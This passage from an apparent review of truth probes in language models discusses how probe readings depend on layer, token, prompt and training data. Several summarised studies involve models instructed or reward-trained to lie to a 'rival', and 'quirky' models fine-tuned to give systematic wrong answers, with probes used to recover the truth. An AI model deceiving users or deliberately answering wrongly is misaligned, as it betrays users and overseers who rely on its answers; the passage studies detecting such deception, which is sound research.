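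Most of the sensitivity came from the link between target and nuisance in the training data. When Klein removed that link, the net effect of the edits stayed within ±0.08 for near-best probes on three of the four pairs. On the fourth, restaurant reviews, edits to the food opinion still moved Qwen's service scores by a median of 0.25, up or down. Probes trained on the linked data relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation, even though negation is naturally more common in negative reviews and first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative ones.

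The argument about T and N holds for any target, so it applies to truth probes even though none of Klein's targets was truth. If true statements in a training set tend to be longer, more familiar or less often negated than false ones, equally accurate truth probes may rely on those attributes to different degrees. They will then disagree about a statement with an unusual combination of attributes, such as a true one that is long, obscure and negated. The sensitivities don't show how much the probability of a factual statement would vary, because they describe scores and were measured on other targets.

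Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found an extreme case of disagreement between truth probes. The system prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and told the model to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted two probes for the true bit, using only conversations with allies. One probe was fitted on conversations with the same system prompt as the test, and the other on conversations with a differently worded prompt.

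Both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The first ranked them almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the answer the model was supposed to give would do. With allies, that answer is always the true bit, so the training labels can't distinguish a probe for that answer from a probe for the truth. However, the prompt states the bit outright, so the experiment doesn't show how often probes for learned facts would disagree like this.

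### Probes trained on different kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. The five kinds were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and also did well on the other four.

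Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did badly on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55 on both, which is close to guessing. The first dataset contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a supposed expert had suggested an answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's. In the second dataset, called expectation-inverted, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

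The labels in the expectation-inverted data are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth whatever the prompt would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing as asked would have an AUROC near 1. The observed AUROC of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently. In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

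A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. So the model may have a general truth direction even though probes trained on one kind of truth transferred poorly, because such training can miss it. Two probes can also be about equally accurate on ordinary facts but differ greatly on sycophantic lies, depending on whether their training data included such lies. A researcher who tested both probes only on facts would have no reason to prefer one.

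Ying and colleagues also looked for several truth directions in the same activations by training a probe on all the datasets, removing its direction and training another on what remained. The first five directions are at right angles to one another, and each classifies statements well in every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. However, pushing activations along a general direction made the model slightly worse at factual questions. After removing further shared directions, they found others that worked on one kind of truth but were close to chance on the rest.

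### Why a wide angle need not mean disagreement

Accurate probes can be at right angles and still give almost identical scores. Suppose activations have two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Probe A has the weights (1, 1) and probe B has (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. For an activation of (2, 0.1), A gives a score of 2.1 and B gives 1.9, which the sigmoid turns into 0.89 and 0.87. The probes give the second number opposite weights, but it hardly varies, so this makes little difference.

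Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes using the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, and its value is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example, it is (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.98.

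The correction matters in practice because the activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100. Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis version explained 98% of the variation in a probe's AUROC on a dataset it was not trained on, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. For instance, the probes for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine close to 0, yet the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The directions from the three recipes in *How Language Models Choose Sides* were also far apart, but the recipes may agree more than those angles suggest.

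A small angle between two probes can be just as misleading. If the second number had a variance of 10,000, probes with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) would have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their scores would have a correlation of −0.98.

Probes with a high Mahalanobis similarity can also disagree. The similarity depends on the test data, and new inputs may vary in other ways. For an activation of (2, 5), probes A and B give scores of 7 and −3, or probabilities of 0.999 and 0.05. Rescaling a probe changes its probabilities but not the similarity.

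Any two accurate probes give similar scores partly because both separate true statements from false ones. Suppose two probes each have an AUROC of 0.98, but their scores are unrelated among true statements and unrelated among false ones. If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, their overall correlation is still 0.68. Even if both probes are perfectly calibrated, they can give the same true statement probabilities of 0.79 and 0.999. This happens when the statement scores one standard deviation below the average true statement on one probe and one above it on the other, and both probes still classify it correctly.

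### Random starting points and untrained probes

CCS probes trained on the same data with the same method can differ because training starts from random weights. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Average accuracy was 99% on statements about cities, with almost no variation. On an entailment dataset, where the probe read the final full stop, it was 82%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. They found that CCS was unreliable on datasets where the two texts in a pair differ in more than one prominent way, because different runs can learn different features.

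Probes with similar accuracy can find different directions. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between CCS probes trained on the same data, with averages ranging from 0.53 for GPT-Neo to 0.88 for the decoder of UnifiedQA. They also tried principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Its average accuracy was 73%, compared with 71% for CCS, but its average cosine similarity with the CCS directions was only 0.17.

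Some of this accuracy requires no training. Fry and colleagues found that probes with random weights averaged 64%, compared with 87% for probes trained on labels. On GPT-Neo, the random probes reached 56% and CCS reached 55%. Random probes beat 50% partly because the evaluation uses labels to choose each probe's sign, so a probe that is wrong 60% of the time is scored as 60% accurate. On some easy datasets, random probes average about 75%, so a CCS probe with 75% accuracy on such a dataset may be no better than a random probe.

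CCS can also find many different directions with similar accuracy. On UnifiedQA, removing the first CCS direction and training again lowers accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and repeating this produces at least 20 such probes, all at right angles to each other. But removing the single direction from the average false text to the average true one lowers both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy. All these probes must therefore rely partly on that direction, so their scores may be more alike than the angles between them suggest. Fry and colleagues did not measure how often different probes agree on the same pairs, leaving that to future work.

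## How much does the reading depend on the layer and token position?

Moving a probe to another layer or token changes the activation it reads, which can reverse the result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements in an early layer ranks negated statements almost exactly backwards, while one trained on the same plain statements in a middle layer ranks the negated ones correctly.

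### How truth reaches the last token

Before the first layer, the vector at the final full stop is the same for every sentence. Attention has to bring in any information about Paris or France that a probe later reads there, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have added. To judge "The city of Paris is not in France", a model has to retrieve the country that Paris is in, compare it with the one named and account for "not". These steps may happen in different layers.

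Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way the comparison could produce a signal that a linear probe can read. They trained a tiny transformer on pairs of facts, each with a subject ("the capital of France") and an attribute ("Paris"). In each example, either both attributes were correct or both were random. Attention in this model adds a vector from the subject, which points towards the attribute memorised for it, to a vector from the stated attribute, which points away from the stated attribute. If the stated attribute is correct, the two vectors largely cancel.

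Suppose that "the capital of France" contributes +3 in the Paris direction, and that every activation also has an entry of 1 in some fixed direction. The attribute "Paris" contributes −3 in the Paris direction, which cancels the +3 and leaves only the fixed entry. "Rome" contributes −3 in the Rome direction instead, so nothing cancels and the vector has a length of √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, a standard step in transformers. If that length is 1, the fixed entry stays at 1 for Paris but shrinks to 0.23 for Rome, so a linear probe can tell the two apart.

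In the trained model, probes could separate true from false only after this rescaling. Ravfogel and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and doubt that large models work exactly this way. They also tested Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks, and a linear classifier was over 95% accurate in every middle and late layer. High accuracy on simple facts therefore doesn't narrow the choice to a single layer.

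### Early facts and late arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer, always on the final token, to find the layer where truth becomes readable. They used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. Their nine tasks require different amounts of work. The table shows the layer where probes start to do well on each task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some examples shortened.

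| Type of statement | Example | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle |
| Count in a list of two | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| Count in a list of five | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late |
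| Two counts in a list of six | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Late |

Probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32, but probes for one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues suggest that a model can look up a simple fact but has to compute a sum before it can compare its result with the one in the statement.

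The counting tasks support this explanation. The model can judge a list of two cities without real counting by checking each city separately, as it would for two facts joined by "and". Probes for these lists did well at the same depths as probes for facts. Performance fell sharply with three cities and changed little with a fourth and fifth. For lists of five, the AUROC was about 0.8 even for probes trained on such lists. But harder statements in these datasets also tend to be longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

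Jayabahu found a similar delay on a different kind of task. When the prompt stated a secret bit outright, a probe could read it by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule given in the prompt, the probe was no better than guessing up to layer 16, but its AUROC rose to 1.000 in later layers.

An early-layer reading near 0.5 can therefore mean that the model has not finished working something out. If an experimenter reads layer 12 and gets 0.95 for the Paris sentence and 0.55 for 37 + 15 = 52, the model may still be computing the sum at that layer, so the 0.55 doesn't show that it is unsure of the answer.

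### Why early probes get negation backwards

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city sentences. In layers 4 to 10, these probes were nearly perfect on other plain sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. They ranked the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France" above the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences ranked negated ones correctly.

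In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had already proposed an explanation for such failures. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true affirmative and true negated statements lie on opposite sides.

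A simplified version shows how this can reverse a probe. Let T be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let P be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. If the two directions are at right angles and have length one, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

h = T · (g·t_G + P·q·t_P),

where g and q are the strengths of the general and polarity-dependent signals. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction 2(g·t_G + q·t_P). It gives these scores:

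affirmative statements: 2T(g² + q²)

negated statements: 2T(g² − q²).

Both signals help with affirmative statements, so the training data give no reason to prefer one. On negated statements they work against each other, and the probe labels true statements false and false statements true whenever q is larger than g.

Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction, which corresponds to g² and q² in this example. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.1 for the general direction and 0.38 for the polarity-dependent one, so the formula predicts reversed scores. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, so the two signals should cancel. By layer 16, the general direction had the larger share, so the formula predicts the correct order. The experiment used logistic regression probes instead of mass-mean probes, but the scores reversed and recovered at roughly these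 depths.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may capture surface features instead of truth. But an early probe may be reading a correct intermediate result that the model has not yet combined with the negation. For the city sentences, T × P is +1 exactly when the city is in the named country, with or without a "not". The polarity-dependent direction therefore tracks whether the city and country match, and the same kind of match arises in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues.

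This also shows how studying a single layer can mislead. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where both directions happen to be about equally strong. They chose it using a common rule, which picks the layer where the average true and false activations are furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same rule in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. But Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, and they argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a universal property of truth directions.

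The two-dimensional account is still useful for training probes, because a dataset with both affirmative and negated statements can separate the two directions. Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a lie detector that was 95% accurate on simple lies and 82% accurate on more complex, realistic ones. It is less clear whether that direction is a basic feature of the model. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it could be a combination of other features, which might not vary together on kinds of text that nobody has tested.

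Poulis and colleagues also compared probe directions from different layers, which is possible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. For simple facts, the directions differed widely in early layers but became much more alike after a sharp change in the middle of the model. They converged less for arithmetic and longer lists. This comparison used ordinary cosine similarity, which can make probes with similar scores look very different, so the reversal on negated statements is stronger evidence that early and late readings disagree.

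### When the model's answer is wrong on purpose

In most probing datasets, a model that knows the truth would also say it, so a probe for the truth is hard to distinguish from a probe for what the model would say. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated the two by training models to make systematic errors. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake if it contained Bob.

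In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high. After "37 + 15 = 52", the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob, and after "37 + 15 = 62" it should do the opposite. Bob's mistakes in other datasets are more natural, such as judging that one sentence contradicts another just because it contains a word like "not".

Mallen and colleagues trained probes at every layer on Alice's prompts only, then tested them on Bob's, where the model's answer differs from the correct one.

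To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues used the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's final layer. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in his final layer and scored against the correct labels. A PGR of 1 means a probe does as well on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does on Alice's.

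They also chose the layer by a rule, taking the earliest one at which the probe's AUROC on Alice's prompts, minus 0.5, was at least 95% of the highest such difference at any layer. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. This favours middle layers over late ones that do slightly better on the training distribution.

With this rule, the best method, a logistic regression that reads both versions of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The same method then had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. So the middle layers of these models usually contain the correct answer in a form that a probe trained on Alice's questions can read on Bob's, even though the models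 go on to give a wrong answer.

Probes from later layers were less predictable. Some still tracked the truth on Bob's prompts, while others matched his wrong answers. CCS rarely matched Bob's wrong answers, but it was less accurate to begin with and recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test.

The correct answer could still be read from late layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, its AUROC in the final layer was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Both the truth and Bob's answer were available in that layer, but the probes trained on Alice's prompts had no training examples that determined which one to track.

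Jayabahu found a starker version of this result in a game where the model should tell an ally the secret bit and lie about it to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations could read the true bit from rival conversations in earlier layers, but by the final layer its average AUROC was 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through the final layer. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

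The final layer does not always reverse such a probe. Two other models each gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of their answers were false. Probes trained on ally conversations still had final-layer AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals, so the late readings were a much better guide to the truth than the models' answers.

Both experiments are limited evidence about ordinary knowledge. In Jayabahu's main task, the probe may be reading a copy of the bit that the model kept from the prompt. Mallen and colleagues taught the models Bob's errors by fine-tuning, mostly with a method that changes the weights only slightly, which could leave an existing truth signal in place and add the error on top. Fine-tuning all the weights gave a similar average PGR (0.53 instead of 0.56), but a model that has learned to deceive in some other way might differ.

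### Which token to read

The usual reason for reading the last token is that attention can bring it information from the whole statement, but attention does not have to move a truth signal there. Ravfogel and colleagues trained versions of the toy model with more than one layer and found that in some training runs, the model encoded truth at the attribute and then copied it to the next token. In other runs, the model computed truth at the later token, and the attribute had no linear truth signal. The best token to read can therefore differ even between models with the same architecture and kind of training data.

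Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to relying on the last token for a similar reason. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" doesn't become true or false until "Latvia", so they would look for the signal there instead of assuming it is still present at the full stop. They also found that ordinary probes give confident results on words such as "the" and "city", which are neither true nor false on their own. This is why their sAwMIL probe reads every token.

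"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" compared probes on the last token alone and on the whole sentence, across 16 models and three datasets. Probes trained on last tokens did much worse on whole sentences, while the paper's own probe, sAwMIL, did about equally well on both. However, the whole-sentence test uses the highest-scoring token, which may be of a kind that the last-token probes never saw in training. Their poor results show that they don't work everywhere in a sentence, but not that the last token lacks information. A three-way probe trained and tested on the last token performed about as well as sAwMIL on the dataset it was trained on. sAwMIL's advantage was larger on other datasets, though its training method may have contributed as well as its choice of tokens.

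A third option is to average the activations over all tokens. With a linear probe, the score of the average activation equals the average of the token scores. Suppose a probe gives the first six tokens of the Riga sentence a score of 0, "Latvia" a score of 4 and the full stop a score of 3. The table shows three ways to turn these scores into a probability.

| Method | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
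| Last token | 3 | 0.95 |
| Highest-scoring token | 4 | 0.98 |
| Average of eight tokens | 0.875 | 0.71 |

If eight more neutral words came before the claim, the average would fall to 0.44 and the probability to 0.61, even though the evidence about the claim would be the same. Training a probe on averaged activations would correct the overall scale, but sentence length could still affect the result.

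Averaging activations across tokens may help a probe work on different kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues compared using the last token, the average over tokens, and every token separately. They chose the average, with logistic regression, because it had the highest AUROC when probes were tested on other kinds of truth. But they had picked the five candidate layers using averaged activations, which may have given averaging an advantage.

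Some results hardly depend on position. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which probed for errors in models' answers, found consistent trends across three positions: the last token of the whole answer, the token just before the key phrase and the last token of that phrase. Poulis and colleagues found that replacing the colon at the end of one template with a full stop barely changed the probe directions, especially in later layers.

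Other comparisons change more than the token position. Logistic regression recovered 81% of the gap between Alice and Bob when it read the final prompt token and 89% when it read the answer tokens of a contrast pair, but the contrast pair also gave it two activations instead of one. Jayabahu compared models that lied equally reliably, some because of their instructions and others because of reward training. At the position where the model predicts its answer, probes completely reversed the truth in both groups. Three tokens earlier, the reversal was weaker in the reward-trained models. That offset can fall on different parts of the prompt in different models, because Llama's chat format puts more tokens between the question and the answer than Gemma's does.

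### One verdict or several quantities?

Suppose a probe gives "Surat is in India" a probability of 0.90 in a middle layer and 0.30 in the last layer. The layers may be stages in forming a single judgment. If so, the model has more information to use by the last layer, and 0.30 is the better estimate of its credence. Alternatively, layers may represent different quantities, such as whether a statement is true and whether the model is about to affirm it. In that case, 0.90 could be the model's credence and 0.30 a prediction of whether it will affirm the statement.

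If layers are stages of processing, early readings should fail on statements that need more processing, and later ones should correct them. The reading should then stay the same once the model has finished evaluating a statement. The late appearance of arithmetic, the delay for the inferred bit, the recovery on negated statements and the convergence of directions for simple facts all fit this well. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds some indirect support. In predicting whether a model's next answer would be truthful, it found that differences between layers added little predictive value beyond the average score across layers.

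If layers carry different quantities, a probe that was right about Bob's prompts in a middle layer could follow his errors in a later one because the model needs to prepare his answer before giving it. This shift is hard to explain if the layers are stages towards one verdict, since the later layer has no new evidence that 37 + 15 is 62. The different-quantities view also explains why the probe's reading becomes inaccurate when truth and output differ, but can stay accurate through the last layer for simple facts.

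Late layers can carry the truth as well as the output, and a probe trained on examples where the two agree may pick up either. Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts or on rival conversations could still read the truth in the final layer. In Jayabahu's game, including rival conversations in the training data removed all disagreement between early and late layers.

For ordinary factual statements, it is harder to tell whether late readings follow the truth or the model's coming answer. Poulis and colleagues' results can't show which, because they did not compare their probes with what the models said. All these experiments measured ranking or classification, so they don't show how far the probabilities differ between layers. Interpreting such a difference would require calibrating the probes at each layer on the same statements, including some on which the model's answer differs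 from what it appears to know.

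## How much does the reading depend on the prompt?

A prompt can change a probe's output by changing the activation that the trained probe reads. If the experimenter also used the prompt to train the probe, it can change the probe itself. Whether a change in output is a fault depends on what the new text adds. The table shows how a rational credence of 0.80 in "Surat is in India" should respond to four changes to the prompt.

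| Change | Example | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | "An atlas lists Surat among India's largest cities." | Above 0.80 |
| Unrelated statement | "Light is a kind of nonliving thing." | 0.80 |
| Different wording | "In India, Surat is." | 0.80 |
| Negation | "Surat is not in India." | 0.20 for the negated statement |

### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues tested how probes respond to evidence and to irrelevant text. They used Llama-2 (7B and 13B) and OLMo-7B, the latter both before and after instruction tuning. Each prompt gives one or more premises and then a hypothesis, each labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The probe estimates the probability of the hypothesis.

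The premises come from two datasets, SNLI and EntailmentBank. SNLI premises describe a picture the model can't see. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet". EntailmentBank uses school science questions, which the model may be able to answer without the premises. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the northern winter count against the hypothesis that New York's shortest period of daylight is in June.

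Schouten and colleagues fitted logistic regression, mass-mean and contrast-pair probes, once on prompts without premises and once on prompts with affirmed premises. They matched the variance of the probabilities across probe families. The table shows results for logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, at the layer with the best accuracy. The probabilities are averages over hypotheses that the premises support.

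| Dataset | Premises in training? | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | Error, random letters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | No | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Relevant premises moved the probabilities in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. In the first row, the probability of supported hypotheses rose from 0.50 to 0.78, and that of contradicted ones fell to 0.24.

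The last two columns give the error, which is how far an irrelevant premise moved the probability divided by how far the relevant one moved it. If a relevant premise raises a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80 and random letters raise it to 0.65, the error is 0.5. A perfect probe would have an error of 0. Probes trained without premises had errors of about 1, so a "premise" such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" typically moved the probability about as much as a relevant one. Including premises in training reduced the errors but left them above 0.5. The larger Llama model was not consistently better. When its probes were trained without premises, their error for random letters was 1.80 on EntailmentBank and 0.53 on SNLI.

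These errors may overstate the problem. The comparison prompt has no premise line, so part of the shift may come from adding any line that ends in "correct". The unrelated premises in SNLI are also not really irrelevant, because they describe other pictures. If a caption says that the picture shows a bald man walking down the street, a rational credence that it shows wet children should fall. Random letters don't have this second problem.

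Denied premises are harder to judge because a model could reasonably treat them in two ways. It could accept the prompt's label, so that a denied premise no longer supports the hypothesis, or it could use its own credence in the premise, so that the label "incorrect" makes no difference. On EntailmentBank, denying the premise lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.60, which is closer to accepting the label. On SNLI, it lowered the probability only from 0.90 to 0.81, which is closer to ignoring the label. But the model can't see the picture that the caption describes, so it has little basis for its own credence in the caption. A simpler explanation is that the reading depends mostly on the caption's content and hardly at all on whether the prompt calls it incorrect.

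Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and unaffected by the premises, so no layer gave the model's credence in the hypothesis alone. In OLMo's later layers, instruction tuning made the readings more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Accuracy and consistency were also highest at different layers. In Llama-2-13B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises was 93% accurate at layer 17, but its consistency errors were lowest overall at layer 9, where it was only 63% accurate.

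Schouten and colleagues then changed the activations and left the text alone. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the word that labels each affirmed premise, and at the full stop after it, towards the "false" end of a probe's direction. The size of the shift was the distance between the average true and false activations. When they read the hypothesis with the same direction, supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as if the model now gave the premise a lower probability.

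The model's processing of the hypothesis must therefore depend partly on where the premise lies along that direction. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, and logistic regression directions had less effect than the other two families. By comparison, affirming the premises raised credence in supported hypotheses by 35 to 40 points in this model, measured with probes trained with premises, so the direction probably carries only part of a premise's influence.

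### Conversations and roles

Some added text is hard to classify as either evidence or irrelevant. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B, using general questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then told the model it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few examples, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones.

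This probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one that included opposite-day prompts with the correct labels. Its readings still reversed in other conversations, including one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe came to favour the wrong answers to questions about the conversation's topic, while its readings on general science questions stayed about the same. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, where a probe could first reliably read factuality, and continued through the later layers.

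A replayed transcript from another model had a similar effect, so Gemma did not have to write the conversation itself. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

A transcript in which a chatbot praises chakras is poor evidence about chakras, so it should hardly change a rational credence. But Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation sets up. If the probe reads what is true according to that role, the reversal correctly reflects the role but doesn't measure what the model believes outside it.

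### Asking whether a statement is correct

Asking the model whether a statement is correct adds no evidence about the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare sentences with probes trained on the same sentences placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. For arithmetic and counting tasks, the directions were more alike in the last layers.

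Poulis and colleagues also tried other questions, including whether the statement was true or false and whether the model was able to evaluate it. Probes trained with any of these questions had very similar directions, so the largest difference was between prompts with a question and prompts without one.

Probes whose directions are at right angles can still give similar scores, so testing the bare-sentence probes on the prompts with a question gives stronger evidence. AUROC fell sharply at some layers for plain and negated facts. It fell by a large amount at all layers for counting tasks, and by less for arithmetic.

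If a template added the same amount to every score, AUROC would not change, but the probabilities would. A shift of −2, for example, would take the Paris sentence from a score of 3 to 1, and from a probability of 0.95 to 0.73. An experimenter can remove such a shift by subtracting each template's average activation, but that requires many statements in the same template, so it doesn't help with a single assertion in the middle of a conversation.

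The question also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts when both were bare sentences. With a question, their average AUROC on simple facts was 0.96. In the Gemma models, the clearest improvement was for probes trained on counting tasks and tested on simple facts. Transfer may improve because a question makes the model prepare the same kind of verdict for every task. If so, the probe may be reading the answer the model is about to give.

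Poulis and colleagues ran controls to find which part of the template mattered. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions were close to those for bare sentences. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright.", the directions still differed from those for bare sentences, but by less than with a real question. However, transfer between tasks looked the same as for bare sentences.

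The word "Answer:" therefore seems to account for much of the change in direction, while the improved transfer depends on the question. No template added "Answer:" to a sentence without a prefix, so the effect of that word alone is unknown.

### Wording that changes what the probe learns

Prompts can have a larger effect on probes trained without labels, because there are no labels to specify which feature the probe should find. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) tests three natural prompt templates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" template begins with instructions to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths. The "professor" template describes a Professor Smith who was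 given the same instructions.

On DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default template than with the other two. The difference was largest for principal component analysis and for k-means, which sorts activations into clusters. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and on one of them, T5-11B, accuracy was mostly at chance with every template.

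Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructions to read a question literally should not affect a method that detects knowledge, and that the method's rationale gives no reason to prefer one prompt over another. But the instructions may be relevant, because someone who asks what happens if you break a mirror may want to hear about the superstition, in which case "seven years of bad luck" is a good answer. Asking for a literal reading changes the claim being assessed, so a rational credence could change too.

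Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word and were no better than chance at classifying the reviews. CCS gave mixed results across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, and many of those runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

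When the prompt instead included a character's opinion of the review, the unsupervised methods mostly learned that opinion. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by both changes, but it also tended to follow the opinion if the prompt repeated it enough times. Logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all the experiments.

A probe trained with labels can still fail when questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. In all five architectures, its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back all had about the same effect.

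*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) got a much more favourable result with a probe for correct answers. It put phrases such as "To be precise" and "In other words" before each answer. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on the altered answers to new questions. The added phrases accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers.

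The two results are less contradictory than they look, because an introductory phrase leaves the answer intact, while a paraphrase changes the words of the question. The 5.4% is also low partly because the experiment measured variance only in directions chosen to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* used harsher changes, including typos and the inverted word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). It concluded that representations of truthfulness depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to the model's training data.

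### Statements and their opposites

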